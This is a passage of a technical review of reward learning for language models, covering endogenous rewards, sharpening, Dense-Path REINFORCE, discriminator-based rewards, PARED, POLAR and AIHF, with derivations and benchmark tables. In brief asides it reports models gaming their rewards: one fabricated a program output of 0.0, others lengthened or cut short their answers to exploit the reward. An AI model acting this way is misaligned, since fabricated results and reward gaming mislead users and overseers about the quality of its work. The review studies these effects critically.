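| Process reward model | 58.4% | 51.9% | 80.4% | 79.8 |
| LC-ERD | 65.2% | 58.1% | 82.4% | 91.2 |

LC-ERD beats EndoRM by a large margin on MATH, 11.3 points. The logic score is weaker evidence because it measures agreement with the consensus that LC-ERD trains the model to match, so it does not independently test whether the reasoning is valid.

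It is also unclear which part of the method produces the gain. A fixed shaping function of the state could only speed up learning, but LC-ERD's function changes as the policy trains. Removing the shaping term lowered the MATH score to 58.4%, while removing the consensus lowered it only to 61.2%, still well above EndoRM. Verified solutions therefore seem to explain only part of the improvement.

The MATH scores also look inconsistent. The paper describes the test as covering Levels 4 and 5, so Level 4 should have the same weight in every method's overall score. The published figures instead imply a weight of 58% for LC-ERD, 65% for EndoRM and 96% for InfiGUI-R1, another method in the comparison.

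The paper's proof that the filtered reward is unbiased assumes that the answer check accepts only logically valid solutions. But in one of the paper's examples, two errors cancel and produce the right answer, so that solution would pass the check and enter the consensus.

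## Why would training a model on its own recovered reward improve it?

A reward computed from a model's own logits contains no information the model lacked. Training on it can still improve the model's answers, mainly by making its most likely responses more likely. This helps when likely answers tend to be right but hurts when they tend to be wrong or too short. Dense-Path REINFORCE, a method from October 2025, avoids part of the problem by rewarding the difference between two checkpoints of the same model.

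### The optimum for a model's own reward

The total endogenous reward of a response is $\alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model that supplies the logits. Suppose training maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus with the same weight $\alpha$. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\log \pi_0(y \mid x))$, which is $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The model is already optimal for this objective, so exact training would leave it unchanged.

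Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove a more general result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They consider reward models that are sums of a policy's log-probabilities, where that policy belongs to the same class as the policies being trained. Fitting such a reward to data and then optimising it exactly, with an entropy bonus, gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the data directly. Their proof is for preference data, but they note that the argument also works for demonstrations.

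The analysis also covers a simple version of SPIN, which treats each demonstration as preferred to a response the model has just written. The gradient terms for the model's own responses average to zero, leaving the SFT gradient, so sampling those responses takes extra computation without adding information.

Reinforcement learning often beats direct fitting in practice, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that this happens when answers are easier to check than to produce. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. This explanation doesn't apply to the endogenous reward, which is as complicated as the policy because it comes from the policy's own logits.

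RLHF normally uses a KL penalty instead of a plain entropy bonus. If $\pi_0$ is also the reference model and $\alpha = 1$, the RLHF solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big)}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}}.$$

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula and calls the effect sharpening. With $\beta = 1$, training squares each response's probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row below.

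| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

If only Response 1 is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 65.8% and then to 99.6%. But if Response 1 is wrong and the other two are different wordings of the right answer, accuracy falls from 50% to 34.2% and then to 0.4%.

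Any gains must therefore come from making the answers the model already favours more likely, from a difference between the model that supplies the reward and the one being trained (such as a different checkpoint, or a different prompt as in context distillation), or from approximate optimisation that does not reach the optimum.

Lowering the sampling temperature needs no training and has a similar effect, but it sharpens each token separately. In the earlier two-token example, halving the temperature raises the chance of opening with A from 73.1% to 88.1%. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses raises it to 90.0%, because the tokens that follow A are more predictable than those that follow B. The difference is small here but could be larger in long responses.

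### A theorem about length

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li et al.) argues that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward corrects the errors that build up in imitation. Its Theorem 2, like Theorem 1, assumes an expert who is optimal for a true reward plus an entropy bonus. It also assumes that each token's true reward lies between 0 and 1. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For responses of $T$ tokens, the expert's expected total reward exceeds the original model's by at most about $T^2\varepsilon$ and the trained policy's by at most $2\alpha T\varepsilon$.

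The $T^2$ reflects the compounding errors discussed earlier. For the other bound, Li and colleagues shape the endogenous reward so that it differs from the true reward only by $\alpha$ times the error in each token's log-probability, which adds up to at most $\alpha T\varepsilon$ per response. The trained policy is optimal for the recovered reward, so it scores at least as well as the expert on that reward. It can therefore fall short of the expert on the true reward only because of the error in the recovered reward, which counts twice, once for the expert's responses and once for the trained policy's.

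Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the trained policy is better than the original model, which might do much better than its bound.

The theorem also omits the entropy bonus and the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning step. The trained policy can therefore reach the optimum by always giving the single most likely response. If the model copies the expert perfectly ($\varepsilon = 0$), the theorem implies that this policy is at least as good as the expert, but this follows from the assumption that the expert's most likely response is the best one. For the earlier question about the hottest planet, the trained policy would always give the wrong answer, "Mercury".

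The advantage in length also depends on rewarding every token. Suppose instead that a response earns one point if its final answer is correct and zero otherwise. With 500 tokens, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the model's probability for any complete response is within a factor of $e^{0.5}$ of the expert's. A direct calculation shows that its accuracy is at most 32 percentage points below the expert's. Theorem 2 allows the trained policy to fall short by $2 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 1$ point, which is no guarantee because a response can earn at most one point.

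### Do imitation errors grow with the square of the length?

The quadratic growth comes from an older analysis that counts mistakes one step at a time. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for the log-likelihood loss that SFT uses. Minimising this loss fits the distribution of complete responses. Suppose the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies, one of which is the expert's. Given $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

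$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The length of the response does not appear in this bound. If the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $4R$ times this distance, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With a single right-or-wrong score, $R = 1$ and the bound does not grow with length. With up to one point per token, it grows linearly.

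SFT alone can therefore achieve the linear growth that Theorem 2 gives for reinforcement learning. The two results are consistent because Theorem 2 fixes the largest error on any token, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Their result also requires that the complexity of the policy class not grow with length, which is plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformer language models do.

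The expert in Theorem 2 chooses randomly among responses, which makes imitation harder. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the response length when every step earns a reward. This lower bound applies even to learners that can ask the expert what to do in any state they reach. Reinforcement learning on a reward recovered from the demonstrations can't generally avoid it without an extra assumption, such as Theorem 2's link between likelihood and quality.

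Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse over longer episodes once the researchers scaled the total reward to stay constant. On a text task that required a transformer to close brackets in the right order, errors did grow with length, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex network.

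Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when no available model can match the expert, which is likely when a small model learns from a much larger one. If the best available model is at a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, next-token prediction can choose one whose squared distance is of order $T\varepsilon^2$. They prove that no training objective that adds up losses over individual tokens can avoid this growth with $T$ in the worst case.

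Other ways of learning from the same demonstrations can avoid this problem, but the one Rohatgi and colleagues analyse requires min-max optimisation, which is computationally impractical. So imitation can leave room for improvement, but the endogenous reward comes from the same next-token training and starts with the same errors.

### When likely answers are better answers

A model can often recognise a good answer that it rarely produces. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that calculating the likelihood of a given response takes one pass through the model, but finding the most likely response can be intractable because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Sharpening makes high-likelihood responses easier to produce.

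Huang and colleagues tested several language models on mathematics, logic and science questions and on a number puzzle. They sampled up to 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat a single ordinary sample for every model on every task. It also beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, on at least one task for every model. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

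They then fine-tuned two models on their own responses, using the most likely of 50 for each prompt. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the original model's greedy decoding.

| Model | Task | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2 ± 2.4% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 ± 0.6% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5 ± 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6% |

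These results show that a model can improve without any outside judgement of its answers. But the researchers chose these pairings because sampling had already worked well on them. They also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so typical gains would probably be smaller. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply at first and took about 90% of the training steps to recover.

Sampling more responses sometimes made the results worse. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct performed poorly on some tasks, so its likelihoods predicted correctness poorly. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning needed to reach the right answer.

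Average log-probability per token and majority voting usually gave larger gains than plain log-probability. Averaging removes the direct penalty for length. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. It counts all wordings of an answer together, so in the three-response example the right answer would get 50% instead of separate shares of 30% and 20%. It still fails when most of the model's responses agree on a wrong answer.

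Reinforcement learning only weakly favors the most likely response when another is almost as likely. If one response is 1% more likely than the only alternative, the optimal policy produces it 52.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and only 73.2% of the time even at $\beta = 0.01$. Picking the most likely response from a batch always selects the more likely of the two when both appear. However, the batch must contain the most likely response, so if that response has a probability of 1%, this method requires on the order of 100 samples. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can need fewer samples if it deliberately explores and the model has suitable structure.

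### Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

Li and colleagues tested endogenous rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. A frozen copy of the model supplied the reward while another copy trained on problems from the MATH dataset, with a KL weight of 0.01. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
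| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 20.4% | 1.4 |
| AMC | 42.3% | 49.4% | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 67.4% | 4.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1% | 22.8% | 10.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4% | 34.2% | 5.8 |
| Average | 33.0% | 38.8% | 5.8 |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark, so training on this reward can help, but it is less clear why. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per token, as on Multifaceted-Bench, although the reward in their theory is undiscounted. The 300th token therefore counted about 0.0000002 times as much as the first, and the reward depended mostly on how a solution began and hardly at all on whether its final answer was likely.

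As in the benchmark scores, the discount also leaves part of the soft values in the total. With $V = 0$ at the end, these values add

$$V(s_1) - 0.05\sum_{t=2}^{T} 0.95^{\,t-2}\, V(s_t)$$

to the weighted log-probabilities, so part of the reward may have little to do with either likelihood or quality. On the other hand, discounting greatly reduces the cost of writing a longer solution, which may be why training didn't simply produce very short answers.

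An example in the paper suggests that some of the gain came from better formatting. The problem asks for the smallest positive $a$ for which $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1$ has only real roots. The original model correctly derived the condition $a^4 - 8a^3 + 18a^2 - 27 \ge 0$, which gives the answer 3. It then wrote a Python program to solve the equation and made up an output of 0.0. The trained model gave a concise solution without code. Training that only discouraged the switch to code could have fixed this mistake without improving the model's mathematics.

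Qwen2.5-Math models are also known to improve on mathematics tests after training with random rewards, so a higher score from one of these models is weak evidence that the reward distinguished good solutions from bad ones. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original model. Training runs with a random reward, a reward for correct formatting and a different family of models would help separate these explanations. Testing the original model at a lower temperature would also help, since Li and colleagues tested both models at 0.6.

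### Repetition and collapse

Li and colleagues argue that repeating the process cannot help, because the trained policy is already optimal for the reward recovered from it. This is true if the first round reaches the theorem's optimum, a policy that always gives the same response and so cannot be sharpened further.

But it isn't true for training with a KL penalty, where each round can sharpen the model further. Suppose every round uses the latest model both as the source of the reward and as the reference model, with $\beta = 1$. Each round then squares the latest probabilities:

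| Rounds | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

After three rounds, the model almost always gives Response 1, so its accuracy on this prompt approaches 100% if that response is correct and zero if it is wrong. Over many prompts, accuracy might rise for a while as the model gives its most likely answer to each prompt more often, and then stop improving. Further training would make those answers even more likely without correcting the wrong ones.

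A similar risk exists when the reward comes from the model's current confidence rather than from a frozen copy. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues as using the model's "self-certainty" as a reward. Self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. If training raises the model's confidence and the reward rises with it, the reward encourages still more confidence. A frozen reward avoids this feedback, but optimising it with a weak KL penalty can also remove most of the variety in the model's responses.

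Loss of variety also makes it harder to continue training with other kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO, for example, compares several responses to the same prompt. If the responses are identical, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

Li and colleagues warn that training on endogenous rewards could reinforce biases and factual errors in the base model. They suggest adding occasional human feedback or automatic checks. A little of this feedback could correct a confident mistake, but only if the model still produces the right answer often enough for it to be rewarded.

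### Dense-Path REINFORCE

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues (a different group) use a reward that depends on how the model changed during SFT. They save a checkpoint halfway through SFT, complete the training, and then reward each token by

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. Training starts from the final SFT model, which generates new responses to the same prompts. For each token, the method sums the rewards from that token to the end of the response and uses the total to weight the gradient of the token's log-probability. This is the REINFORCE algorithm with a separate reward for each token, and it needs no value model.

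With a KL penalty towards the SFT model, the optimum for complete responses is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This method extrapolates from the half-trained model past the final SFT model, much as Inverse-Q* does. Suppose the half-trained model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and the final SFT model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives them 46.2%, 41.5% and 12.3%. The method raises the probability of the second response, which became more likely during SFT, whereas plain sharpening would have raised the probability of the first.

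The researchers trained four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset whose demonstrations come from other language models. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with those of the corresponding SFT models. The table gives the win rate, counting ties as half a win, first with the half-trained checkpoint and then without it, where the reward is $\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ alone.

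| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% / 49.8% | 62.5% / 46.4% | 62.7% / 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% / 46.6% | 55.2% / 44.9% | 59.8% / 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% / 44.5% | 60.7% / 40.3% | 59.3% / 42.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% / 50.6% | 58.9% / 48.1% | 66.8% / 48.8% |

With the checkpoint, the method beat SFT in all 12 comparisons, winning 55.2% to 66.8% of the time. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10. These gains came from the original demonstrations and prompts, without any preference labels.

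Removing the checkpoint lowered performance by 10 to 20 points and usually left the model worse than SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to the bias of log-probabilities towards short answers. A 100-token answer with a probability of 90% per token has a log-probability of −10.5, while a one-word answer with a probability of 10% has a log-probability of −2.3. If the reward is the log-probability alone, the model can increase its reward by ending the response early.

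Li and colleagues say that subtracting the half-trained checkpoint's log-probability cancels the bias toward shorter answers, but it may introduce a smaller bias toward longer ones. At the start of training, the policy is the SFT model, so the average reward of its next token is the KL divergence from the SFT model to the checkpoint. This is positive wherever the two models differ, so an extra token there earns a positive reward on average. Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, and the paper doesn't compare response lengths, so part of the gain may come from length.

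### Where the gains might come from

The researchers chose the halfway checkpoint after testing several. Early checkpoints differ greatly from the final model and give large, noisy rewards, while late ones are so similar to it that little reward remains. The researchers also tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results at 1, which means no discount, whereas the training on mathematics described above used one.

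In every comparison, models trained with token-level rewards beat SFT more often than models given the same total reward only at the end of the response. The gap was 11 to 14 points for Mistral but only 1 to 6 points for the other models. In theory, both versions have the same expected gradient, because rewards for earlier tokens don't depend on the choice of the next one. Leaving out those earlier rewards reduces noise, which can make training more reliable, but it doesn't change the goal.

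By a similar argument, adding the soft values to the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it lowered win rates by about 2 to 9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the values are noisy and that removing them makes training more stable. Their formula for the variant with soft values doesn't include the half-trained checkpoint, so its expected gradient would be the same as when using $\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ alone. However, the variant did 8 to 13 points better than $\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ alone on AlpacaEval, so either it did include the checkpoint or noise had a very large effect.

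The paper also contains a theorem about when a higher recovered reward leads to a higher true reward. If training raises the recovered reward by $m$, the true reward rises by at least

$$m - 2T\,\max_{s,a}|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)|.$$

For a 500-token response and a gain of 10 points, this guarantees an improvement only if every token's reward is within 0.01 of its true value. Demonstrations can't determine token rewards that precisely, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

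A simpler explanation is that the method continues the changes SFT was already making. The reward is higher for whatever became more likely in the second half of SFT, and the KL weight of 0.00001 does little to limit the change. Li and colleagues compared their method with SPIN and with GSIL, another method that trains on demonstrations and the model's own responses, and their method had the highest win rate in every case. But they did not compare it with a longer run of SFT, which would show whether the recovered reward adds anything beyond more training on the same demonstrations.

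## How do rewards from demonstrations compare with preference-based training in practice?

Training a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses also gives a reward without preference labels. In a 2024 experiment, such a reward roughly matched a reward model trained on human comparisons when used to pick the best of several answers. In a 2026 experiment, another such reward improved a model that had already been through SFT on the same demonstrations. But stronger language models wrote the demonstrations in both experiments, and neither gave demonstrations and human comparisons the same labelling budget.

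### Turning a classifier into a reward

The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that a response is a demonstration. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\big].$$

If the demonstrators give a response with probability $\pi_E(y \mid x)$, the best possible classifier is $D^* = \pi_E/(\pi_E+\pi)$. Its logit is therefore

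$$\log\frac{D^*(x,y)}{1-D^*(x,y)} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the demonstrators give an answer 6% of the time and the model gives it 2% of the time. The ideal classifier outputs 75%, and the reward is $\log 3$, or 1.10. An answer equally common in both gets zero reward. DPO's implicit reward is also a log-ratio, but here the classifier estimates the ratio from samples, so the demonstrators can be people or closed models whose probabilities are unavailable.

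Averaged over the model's responses, this reward equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the model to the demonstrators. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) contrasts this with SFT, which minimises the forward divergence. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrators wrote, so the model tends to cover all their kinds of answer. The reverse divergence penalises text that the demonstrators would rarely write, so the model may produce only some of these kinds.

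A classifier can give each complete response a single score, like an ordinary reward model, but it then doesn't assign credit to individual tokens as soft-Q methods do. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy, so this approach avoids GAIL's problem with response length. The score also depends on the model's current behaviour. Once the model matches the demonstrators, the ideal classifier outputs 50% for every response, so the reward no longer favours any of them.

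Rewards recovered from behaviour have several possible uses in the RLHF pipeline, and each needs different data.

| Use | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing among several answers (reranking) | Demonstrations and some of the model's responses |
| Replacing the reward model in reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and, usually, new responses throughout training |
| Adding token-level credit to a final score | A source of final scores, plus demonstrations or a model trained on them |
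| Auditing a trained model | The model's responses and those of an earlier version |

### Which examples should the classifier compare?

One way to learn a reward from demonstrations is to train a classifier with the demonstrations as positive examples and the model's responses as negative ones. Sun and van der Schaar warn that this can fail when a person or a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, because the classifier may learn to recognise the author from favourite verbs or formatting. A policy trained on the classifier's score would then copy those habits without giving better answers.

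Their solution is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations first, then use responses from the SFT model as positive examples and responses from the original model as negative ones. Both come from the same network, so their differences mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

With these examples, the ideal classifier's logit is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Anyone with both models could compute this ratio directly. Dense-Path REINFORCE uses the same reward, but with the halfway checkpoint in place of the original model. Training a classifier may still be worthwhile, because in experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models with an added output layer handled paraphrases better than log-ratios did.

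Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH dataset, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote about 25,600 demonstrations for the harmlessness prompts and 42,700 for helpfulness. They used each reward to choose among the SFT model's responses, and GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named in each row.

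| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier against plain SFT | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Human-comparison reward against plain SFT | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |
| Classifier against human-comparison reward | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |

On harmlessness, the classifier clearly beat the reward model trained on human comparisons, and on helpfulness it was slightly behind. This is good evidence that demonstrations can supply a useful reward for reranking, but the test favoured the classifier in two ways. The classifier learned from responses by the same model whose answers it later ranked, while the HH comparisons involve responses from other models. GPT-4 also both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward that favoured GPT-4's style had an advantage.

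Another result has a similar problem. DPO worked better when trained on pairs that ranked GPT-4's demonstrations above the original model's responses than when trained on the human comparisons in the HH dataset. But GPT-4's answers may have been better than both responses in a typical HH pair, so the result may reflect the quality of the text more than the type of label.

### Replacing the reward model: PARED

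*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which restricts the information available to the classifier by reducing each response to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five are the proportions of different topics in the response, which a statistical model infers from the words used. The last is the response's length.

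The classifier is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration. A response with a probability of 80% gets a reward of −0.22, and one with a probability of 20% gets −1.61. People can inspect the weights to see which features raise or lower the reward, which is hard with a neural reward model.

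PARED's simplicity also limits what it can learn. Wiliński and colleagues show that once the model's responses and the demonstrations have the same averages on all 44 features, the best classifier of this form can't tell them apart better than chance. A false date in an otherwise good answer lowers the reward only if it affects one of the features, most likely one of Gemma's scores.

Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, the classifier is refitted to include recent responses, and GRPO updates the policy with a small KL penalty. Refitting matters because a policy trained against a fixed classifier learned to write very long answers.

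In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from the HH dataset twice, once for an adult and once for a child, giving 4,000 demonstrations. The researchers trained a single policy for both audiences but fitted a separate classifier for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where the two verdicts differed. The table gives the win rates for Qwen2.5-3B and a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

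| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B's two scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both SFT models without further demonstrations. Qwen's win rate rose from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children, while Gemma improved mainly on the child prompts. If the excluded pairs are counted as half a win, as in some of the earlier experiments, Qwen's win rate is 73.9% after SFT, 77.1% after DPO and 81.3% after PARED.

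PARED's lead over DPO is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (78.9–84.7% for DPO and 83.0–88.2% for PARED) and don't include variation between training runs. PARED also generated about 80,000 new responses during training, while DPO made one pass through 4,000 saved pairs.

For this DPO baseline, the researchers labelled each GPT-5.1 demonstration as preferred to a saved response from Qwen, rather than using human comparisons. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same demonstrations and doesn't show whether PARED would beat DPO or RLHF trained on people's choices.

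PARED also relies on an AI judge, because it uses scores from Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen, maximising the average of the judge's two scores after SFT made the model worse than SFT alone, so the demonstrations seem to have taught the classifier a better way to combine the features. But for Gemma 3 4B, using the same two scores directly worked much better than PARED. Anyone who already has such a judge would have reason to try its scores directly first.

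It is also unclear why PARED helped after SFT. A classifier could barely distinguish Qwen's SFT responses from the demonstrations, scoring a random demonstration above a random response only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. During PARED training, a measure of the distance between the features of the responses and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge rated the responses higher even though they matched the demonstrations less closely, so closer imitation of these features doesn't explain the improvement.

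### Fewer demonstrations, other data and reranking

With 500 demonstrations, SFT gave Qwen a win rate of 57.9%. PARED reached 64.6% alone and 65.5% after SFT. PARED alone did better than SFT for adults (68.2% against 46.9%) but worse for children (60.8% against 68.6%). PARED therefore helps when demonstrations are scarce, but SFT alone on all 4,000 demonstrations was considerably better than PARED on 500.

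The researchers also trained Qwen on prompts from UltraFeedback with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. SFT alone reached 56.1%, PARED after SFT reached 66.6%, and PARED without SFT reached 71.7%. Whether SFT should come before PARED seems to depend on the data.

For reranking, PARED's classifier chose among 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Its choice beat a random alternative in 58.2% of comparisons (62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults). The difference between the adult result and 50% is within the margin of error. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

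A further test supports Sun and van der Schaar's warning about recognising authors. The classifier scored a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random GPT-OSS response 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both texts, the classifier scored the one written with the demonstration instructions above the one written without them 67.6% of the time. Much of the classifier's accuracy therefore probably came from differences between the two models that were unrelated to the instructions.

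### Combining demonstrations with preference labels

POLAR, a method from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, makes recognising authors the main training task. Its reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response. In pretraining, one language model writes two responses, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a different one writes $B_1$. The loss is

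$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(r(x,A_1,A_2)-r(x,A_1,B_1)\big),$$

so the reward model learns to give a higher score to a pair with the same author. The researchers used 184 language models and checkpoints to generate the text. With so many authors, the reward model may learn to detect many kinds of difference, including some that matter to people. No person labels anything at this stage, but pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs for 175 hours.

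Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. After pretraining, the reward model learned from these rankings to score the second-best response higher than the worst one, with the best response as the reference. In a test of predicting which response people preferred, a 1.8-billion-parameter version was right 66.3% of the time after pretraining alone and 74.0% after training on the rankings.

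The reward model also needs a reference response for every prompt during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models supplied 1.25 million of these references, which are effectively demonstrations. In one published example, the question is how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference is one sentence long. An exact copy scores 0.69, a short correct paraphrase −1.34, a correct answer that spells out the word −6.48, and a short wrong answer −9.52. The correct answers all score above the wrong one, but a correct answer scores much lower when it is written differently from the reference.

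Dou and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of the human labels by training several reward models on the same rankings and using each to train InternLM3-8B. This open model averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks beforehand, and the table gives its average after training with each reward model.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
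| Rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, rankings and references | 62.6 | 63.2 |

With the same human labels, pretraining added 3.1 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. This is strong evidence that unlabelled text can make preference labels more useful. InternLM3-8B scored 56.4 after SFT on the same references, so the gains did not come from copying the reference answers.

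It is less clear whether POLAR needs fewer labels than other reward models. Dou and colleagues say that it needs 150,000 labelled examples while other methods need tens of millions, and they list 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But they also describe that model as trained on 80,000 preference pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 examples.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, train on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. They argue that separate stages underuse the data and leave the reward model poorly matched to the responses that the policy later writes. Their method, AIHF, alternates between updating the reward and the policy. In simplified form, it looks for the reward that maximises

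$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pref}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$ under a KL penalty and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. Substituting the formula for $\pi_r$ shows that the first expectation has the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

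Training raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers that of the policy's own, as a classifier would. The second expectation is the usual objective for a reward model. The two kinds of data can complement each other, since a choice between two mediocre answers doesn't show what an excellent one looks like, and demonstrations rarely show which faults are worst. AIHF uses demonstrations to supplement preference data, which it still needs.

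A direct test would have one group of annotators write demonstrations and another compare responses for the same number of hours. If writing an answer takes ten times as long as choosing between two, 4,000 demonstrations take as long as 40,000 comparisons. The experiments with Inverse-RLignment, PARED and POLAR did not include this test, and language models wrote their demonstrations or references with little human time. The largest model trained in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

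### Adding credit to a sparse reward

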